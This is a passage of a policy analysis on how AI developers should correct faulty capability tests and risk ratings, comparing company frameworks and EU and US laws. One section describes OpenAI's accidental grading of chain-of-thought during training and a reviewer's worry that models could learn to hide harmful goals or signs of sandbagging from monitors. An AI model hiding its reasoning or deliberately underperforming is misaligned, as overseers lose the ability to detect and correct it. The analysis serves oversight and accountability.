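A short provisional period lets the developer decide again soon with better evidence. It does not necessarily change the break-even chance, because two weeks of exposure is less serious than a year of it, and the same is true of needless restrictions.

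The rule's answer is imprecise because its inputs are imprecise. The ratio of 50 is an illustration, and it is hard to compare possible deaths with delayed research. A developer could choose a ratio that produces the rating it wants. The developer should therefore record its estimates before the re-test and explain any later change.

### Whether raising and lowering should need the same evidence

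The cost rule sets the same break-even chance for raising and lowering a rating, but lowering one usually takes more evidence. If the break-even chance is 2%, a modest suspicion that the model is above the threshold is enough to raise its rating, while lowering the rating requires more than 98% confidence that the model is below the threshold.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A re-test detects the capability 80% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm. One re-test that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 17%, a second to 4% and a third to less than 1%. The developer would therefore need three such results to lower the rating, or four if the harm were 500 times the cost. This calculation assumes that the re-tests are independent. If all three use the same poor harness, the second and third add little evidence.

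The Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction, has stricter rules for lowering a species' risk category than for raising it. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2025) tell assessors to move a species to a higher-risk category without delay. They may move it to a lower-risk one only after it has gone at least five years without meeting the criteria for the higher category. If the original category was a mistake, they can correct it at once, but they should recheck the species against all the criteria.

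Lowering a risk rating too early can remove the protection that kept the risk down. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) describes the woylie, a small Australian marsupial that assessors moved from endangered to a lower-risk category in 1996. Its population soon fell by 90%, and assessors classified it as critically endangered in 2008. One species doesn't show how often this happens, but the same reasoning applies to AI. A year without known misuse under strict safeguards is weak evidence that a model would be safe without them.

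IUCN's five-year wait before lowering a species' threat category would make less sense for an AI model. Animal populations rise and fall, so several good years are informative. A stored checkpoint doesn't change, so waiting helps only if people keep looking for better ways to use it. Several independent attempts to bring out the capability would be more useful than a fixed number of years. IUCN's rule for mistakes is easier to apply to AI. A developer that finds an error could lower a rating promptly, but only after reassessing all the evidence, since the remaining tests might still support the higher rating.

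There are serious objections to making ratings hard to lower. Restrictions can block health researchers, a concern OpenAI executives raised with staff, according to The Decoder. Delays to research on vaccines or treatments can also lead to deaths. If a proper estimate of these costs reduced the harm-to-cost ratio from 50 to 5, the break-even chance would rise from 2% to 17%, and two clean re-tests would be enough in the example above.

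If ratings can never be lowered and every new model is rated High, the rating no longer helps anyone distinguish between models. A rule against lowering ratings is meant to encourage caution, but it could make developers hesitate to give a precautionary rating because they expect it to be permanent.

These objections are a good reason for a developer to state, when it gives a rating, the conditions under which it would lower it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The company could also list the results that would end a precautionary rating. Had it done so for GPT-5, outsiders would have had a standard for judging the reported lowering of that model's rating.

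### One-sided scrutiny

A developer can bias its ratings even if every correction it makes is accurate. Suppose faults have distorted four tests of a model, two making it look too dangerous and two making it look too safe. If the developer investigates only the worrying results, it will correct the first two tests but not the others, and the remaining errors will make the model look safer than it is.

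An email from one Moody's committee member, written soon after the discovery, shows how this kind of bias can start. The bank's conflicting result had led Moody's to examine its code. But once the error threatened existing ratings, the member was inclined to accept more lenient settings within the possible range, to limit the effect on ratings and avoid "a hint that the model has a bug".

Critics can make the opposite mistake by examining only reassuring results. If they do this because they think underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, a cautious rating rule would be a better safeguard, because others can see and dispute it. When audits are selective, nobody can tell how much caution went into the final rating.

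The developer can reduce this bias by fixing its audit rules before it sees any results. It could, for example, audit every test with a score within ten points above or below the threshold, plus a random fifth of the others. It should check the same number of tasks and spend the same amount of time whether a result is welcome or unwelcome. Where possible, the experts should not know which outcome would suit the developer. Similarly, Article 8 requires credit agencies to review their ratings and methods at least once a year, whether or not anyone has complained.

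People who did not build or run the original test should check the correction. Colleagues from another team can start quickly and see confidential records, but their employer has a stake in the result. An outside organisation is more independent but depends on the developer for access. Using both is worthwhile for an important rating. Each should start from the preserved files and reproduce the old score before looking at the proposed correction.

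A developer could also publish how many audits it has opened, how many raised a score and how many lowered one. If faults were equally likely to make scores too high or too low, the chance that at least nine of ten corrections would lower the score is only about 1%. Many common faults, such as wrong reference answers and weak elicitation, make a model look less capable than it is, so correcting them raises its score. A long series of corrections that nearly all lowered capability scores would therefore need an explanation.

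### Making the decision and changing the safeguards

The people who gave the original rating should provide evidence, but others should decide whether to change it. Moody's left the decision to the committee whose ratings were in question. The company's written principles did not stop the committee from considering the company's reputation, and the executive who certified Moody's description of its procedures to the SEC did not know what had happened. Someone outside the deciding group should therefore be able to read the minutes and any objections.

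The group can confirm the rating, raise it or lower it. If the correction removes the evidence for the lower rating but does not show that the model has reached the threshold, the group should assign the higher rating as a precaution.

When a rating rises, the developer should begin with the measures that take effect fastest. It can switch off a risky feature, or tighten filters and restrict access while it works on more precise safeguards. If this is not enough, it may have to withdraw the model. It should also search its records since release for misuse that the old safeguards missed, and decide what to do about the users involved. After users asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, OpenAI suspended their accounts but reported no incidents to the authorities, according to The Decoder.

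Stricter safeguards can affect some users less than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, though this figure does not show how much of the blocked activity was harmful. The card also acknowledges that the safeguards can interfere with harmless work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for trusted defenders. Such arrangements reduce the disruption that overly strict safeguards cause, which makes it easier for the developer to keep a higher rating for longer.

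When a rating falls, the developer should remove safeguards in stages and continue monitoring. The developer can restore a filter within days, but users will keep any dangerous instructions they received before then.

### What a correction notice should contain

The developer may need to publish twice. It can issue a short notice naming the model and the rating in doubt as soon as it knows the rating needs review and has put provisional safeguards in place. It can publish the full correction once the review is complete, and should do so even if the rating stays the same, because other people may have used the faulty score.

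The original system card should remain available, with a dated correction next to the affected result. OpenAI included a change log in its GPT-5.6 card and marked a passage about a new testing method as "Added August 3, 2026", so readers of the July version can tell which part is new.

A notice should also explain why the rating changed. IUCN requires assessors to attribute a change in a species' category either to a real change in its status or to another cause, such as better information or incorrect data, but not to both. In one of IUCN's examples, the estimated population of an endangered species rises from 150 to 400. The known population grew by only 50, and the other 200 animals belong to a previously unknown, stable group. Assessors attribute the change to new information, because the species should already have been in the lower-risk category.

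AI developers should be able to record more than one reason for changing a rating. In the 80-task example, correcting the test and updating the model would each have been enough to raise the rating. A developer that had to choose one reason could name the update and leave out its own mistake, much as Moody's cited market conditions.

### OpenAI's accidental grading disclosure

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly given graders access to the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. Many of its models write out this reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. OpenAI's policy is not to grade the reasoning directly, because a model might learn to hide thoughts that lower its score. The error is a useful test of what a notice should contain.

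This error was in training, not in a capability test, but it still matters for risk ratings because testers search a model's reasoning for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. If training had taught the model to leave out such signs, their absence would be less reassuring.

OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The Mexican news site SDP Noticias also summarised the disclosure. The table shows what a notice should contain and what OpenAI provided, according to these two accounts.

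| What a notice should contain | OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Models and versions affected, with dates | GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models; neither account gives dates |
| What went wrong and how the developer found it | Three kinds of grading error, which OpenAI found with an automated scan of past training runs |
| Size of the error | The share of training samples affected, but not the total amount of training |
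| Results with and without the error | A repeat of the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Effect on the risk rating, and the reason | Neither account mentions a rating |
| Possible harm and remaining doubts | OpenAI found no significant loss in its ability to monitor the models; Redwood identified effects that the tests could have missed |
| Repairs and changes to safeguards | Corrected reward systems, wider automated detection and stronger internal guidance |
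| Effect on later models | GPT-5.5 was unaffected by the grading error |
| Outside review and its limits | Redwood reviewed a draft, and OpenAI added answers to its most important questions |

OpenAI thought the error had done little damage for two main reasons. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the models' reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the error had raised about deploying these models.

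The remaining concern was effects too small or too specific for those measurements to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one out of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the model's score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such warning signs at about 3%. That is above the 2% break-even in the earlier example, but it would not justify a higher rating by itself, because the reviewer thought the effect would make little difference to the direct risk from these models.

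Readers can't assess this possibility without knowing how much training took place, and OpenAI withheld that figure because it is commercially sensitive. The reviewer suggested that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those, the error could have affected as many as 1.5 billion tokens, which is a large amount of training despite the small percentages. OpenAI could have shown the figure to the reviewer in confidence and let the reviewer state whether it changed the conclusion.

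The two accounts also differ on the affected share. Redwood gives 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, while SDP Noticias gives under 0.6% for that model and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. A notice should give such figures in a table with one row per model, so readers are less likely to confuse them.

Redwood's reviewer found OpenAI's case reasonable if readers assume the missing information supports it, but "absolutely not convincing" if they assume the company reported selectively. The outside review still improved the disclosure. It also noted for context that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

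### Reviewing later models

A faulty result can affect the ratings of models that never took the original test. The developer should search later system cards for any use of the result as a baseline or as evidence that a new model was no more dangerous than its predecessor. It should also find other tests that used the same faulty checker or harness.

A later model's rating may need to change, depending on how the developer used the earlier model's result. If the developer relied only on a comparison with the earlier model, like the one between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the later model needs its own assessment. If a sound, independent test also put the later model below the threshold, its rating may stand without the comparison. If the developer used the old score only to show how much the later model had improved, it should correct the published comparison but need not change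 the rating.

The search should also cover how later models were trained. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so Redwood's reviewer worries that a flaw in one model's reasoning could pass to its successors. A later model could inherit the effects of accidental grading even if no grader saw that model's reasoning. The developer would have to test the later model directly, because correcting the earlier model's records would not show whether the flaw had spread.

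## What company frameworks and laws require

Few rules on AI cover faulty tests as directly as the EU's rule for credit rating agencies does. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework expressly requires the company to reassess a model after finding an error in a capability evaluation. The closest equivalent to the credit rating rule is a provision in a voluntary EU code of practice. Most of the other rules are triggered by a new model, a change to an existing one or an incident, and a scoring error may involve none of these.

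### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's examples include a new frontier model, a significant change in how people can use an existing model, and an update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Discovering that a grader rejected correct answers changes neither the model nor its deployment, so the framework does not clearly require a new assessment. OpenAI does promise to follow advances in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed", but this promise has no deadline and covers the tests rather than the ratings already based on them.

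OpenAI's framework is stricter about safeguards than about capability tests. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are sufficient. A capability score that is too low can expose the public to as much risk as a broken filter, so there is little reason to require a review only for the filter. OpenAI could remove most of this difference by making the same commitment for tests.

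OpenAI can ask its Safety Advisory Group to handle a report urgently when the company's understanding of a model's safety changes. It could do this after finding that an evaluation error had hidden a dangerous capability, but it is not required to. Employees can report suspected violations of OpenAI's framework, and the company commits to investigating them. However, ignoring a faulty test might not be a violation.

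OpenAI's chief executive can lower a rating in the same way he makes other decisions under the company's framework, and the board can reverse him. OpenAI must document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. The company promises to publish information only for "major deployments", so it does not have to announce a lower rating for a model already in use.

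OpenAI sets stricter conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to competition than for lowering a model's risk rating. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires for its own models. But it must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Lowering a rating can remove the same safeguards without any public acknowledgement.

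OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these rules. Much of the existing text dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating, it still linked to the 2025 version.

### How much the 2025 framework guarantees

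In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework obliges, encourages or permits people at OpenAI to do. They concluded that it does not guarantee any practice that reduces risk, partly because the chief executive controls the advisory group and its resources. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that OpenAI had given 21 of them low priority for testing.

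Their point about the chief executive matters for revisions, because someone who can bypass the advisory group before a release can also bypass it when changing a rating. Some of their other arguments are weaker. They say the framework lacks guarantees partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of any company policy. They also claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, but they infer this from its decision to drop that label. Citing a 2024 announcement, they describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, but he had left the committee in September of that year.

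OpenAI's position has changed since the analysis. In May 2026, it published its Frontier Governance Framework, explaining how it meets legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the EU code. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it, so OpenAI's commitments in it have legal force in California. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy.

The OpenAI governance framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But its second and third tiers for biology repeat the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, so a model that OpenAI no longer considered High would normally also drop from the second tier to the first.

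It is less clear who at OpenAI would investigate an old test. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The answer matters because rechecking a released model takes staff time that could go to testing the next one.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

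Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models in public use on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A corrected assessment should appear in the next report. If Anthropic found an error in an assessment just after the date covered by one report, readers might wait about seven months for the correction.

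Anthropic promises an earlier analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also promises one if it discovers that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither condition covers a flawed biology evaluation of a model that is already public.

Each Risk Report must also review certain past events, such as changes in safeguards and missed safety goals. Anthropic does not list faulty tests among them. But it must publish the evidence and reasoning for every model covered, and it commits to being "direct, candid, and informative", so it could hardly leave out a known error that affected its conclusions. Anthropic used its August 2026 report to revise two of its assessments.

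Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on a Risk Report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, the two executives could lower a biology rating on their own. But at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

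Outside review is compulsory in only two cases:

- The report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk.
- The trust asks for a review.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. The check does not assess whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, so it could miss a wrong score that had gone through every required step. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the greater transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still largely depend on self-reporting.

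Anthropic has disclosed weaknesses in its tests before, in an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Another round of evaluations had finished three days late. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed work produced worse elicitation.

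The disclosure is a useful precedent because it covers faults that did not change a rating. But Anthropic judged the importance of its own mistakes, and the review includes no results from repeating the weak tests with better elicitation, which would have been better evidence that the original scores were close enough.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind allows for changes to a model's safety case after release and sends major changes to an internal governance body. It also aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not reduced. That aim could apply if a correction showed a model was more dangerous than the company had believed, but would not normally apply if the company lowered a rating.

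### The EU code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they are meeting these requirements. Those that sign it give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which contains the risk assessment and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

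A company that has signed the code must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons no longer hold in an important respect. The code's examples of such grounds include developments suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. A serious scoring error can therefore require an update even if the model has not changed. The company must complete the update within a reasonable time and then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. It must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

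OpenAI commits to the same general rule in its governance framework. The examples it gives are further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents, but not faulty tests. Because these are only examples, the rule should still cover a test error that undermines OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risk.

OpenAI's six-monthly check could cause more confusion. At each check, the company decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A scoring error does not change a model's capabilities, so someone who applied only this exception could conclude that no update was needed, even though the general rule required one.

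OpenAI has set a 30-day deadline for publishing material changes to its governance framework, along with its reasons. It could adopt the same deadline for changes to a model's rating. Developers could also start from METR's (2025) template, which is based on the EU code and has separate sections on updating Model Reports and on independent external assessors.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check whether a correction is right, which an ordinary reader of a system card usually cannot do. These powers also apply to companies that have not signed the code,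 because the Act binds them too.

### State laws in the United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarize the risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. A developer that revises the risk rating of an unchanged model does not have to publish a new report.

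The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in the original rating would probably fall within this exception. Repeating the rating after discovering the error is harder to defend. The law does not specify whether leaving an old system card online counts as repeating the statement.

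California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, but not an error in scoring an evaluation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the website TensorFeed. The law also protects employees who raise certain safety concerns, so an employee who believed that lowering a model's risk rating created a serious danger could report it outside the company.

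The legal force of a company's promise depends on which document contains it. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to address SB 53 and other legal requirements, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If Anthropic published a Risk Report late, it would break its own policy but not necessarily the law. If it failed to follow the compliance framework, it could face a penalty.

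New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. A scoring error alone is again unlikely to qualify as an incident. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits from 2028. These audits could help uncover faulty ratings if the auditors examine test answers and grading. An audit that only checked whether a company followed its procedures would have the same weakness as Anthropic's annual check.

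### A biology rating lowered after three months

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 September 2026 with the higher rating in biology and filters that block dangerous requests. On 1 December, it discovers that the grader marked wrong answers as correct. Correcting the error lowers the score from 56% to 47%, below the indicative threshold of 50%. The developer wants to lower the rating and remove the filters. It has signed the EU code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply in full.

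If the developer were OpenAI, the evaluation error alone would not clearly require a new assessment under its Preparedness Framework. Removing the filters probably would, because the model could plausibly still be above the threshold and the existing safeguards report would no longer describe the product. The advisory group should then review the change before it takes effect, although the chief executive could act without the group. OpenAI would not have to tell the public that it had lowered the rating.

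If the company were Anthropic, the removal might also break promises in its last Risk Report. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards consistent with what a report describes or to record notable changes, usually in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Its last report came out in August 2026, so the next would be due between November 2026 and February 2027.

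Under the EU code, the corrected score alone supports the developer's view that the risk is acceptable, because the model now appears less capable. But removing the filters removes one of the main reasons for that view, so the developer should reassess the risk and update its Model Report first. Starting the update as soon as the developer confirms the scoring error would be sensible, since the original assessment was inaccurate whether or not the filters stay.

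In California, the developer would not need to publish a new transparency report, because removing an external filter does not modify the model. But its original report might still describe the filters as protection against biological misuse. Leaving that description uncorrected would create a greater legal risk than the original scoring error, which the developer made in good faith. Adding a dated correction to the report would largely remove that risk.

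GPT-5's system card raises a similar question because its wording stayed the same after OpenAI reportedly lowered the model's rating, although SB 53 did not yet apply at that time. A note giving the current rating would have avoided the problem.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Reassessment required in this case | Deadline | Who must be told | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Not clearly for the error; probably before removing the filters | Before the change | Advisory group; no public notice of the lower rating | Board, and outside testers if OpenAI involves them |
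| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | No separate reassessment; the next Risk Report must cover the model | Three to six months after the last report | Board, trust, staff and public | Outside reviewers, if the trust asks |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Voluntary | Internal review of major changes to the safety case | No fixed deadline for a test error | Governments only if the remaining risk is serious | Internal governance body |
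| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act's duties are binding | Yes, if the error or the removal of filters undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Reasonable time, then five business days to give access | AI Office | Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Only if the developer's published framework requires it | None for a new rating | No notice of the new rating, but public statements must not mislead | Attorney general |
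| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None yet | None yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | None yet | None yet | Nobody yet | Auditors from 2028 |

The rules would be more demanding if the grader had marked correct answers wrong and the developer had rated the model's risk too low. The EU code would clearly call for an update, because the developer would have accepted the risk based on an underestimate of the model's capabilities. OpenAI could use its urgent procedure, and Google DeepMind might have to consider informing governments. But Anthropic's two conditions for an early public analysis still would not apply, because the model was already public and the error concerned biology. Anthropic could strengthen the safeguards immediately but wait until its next Risk Report to explain why.
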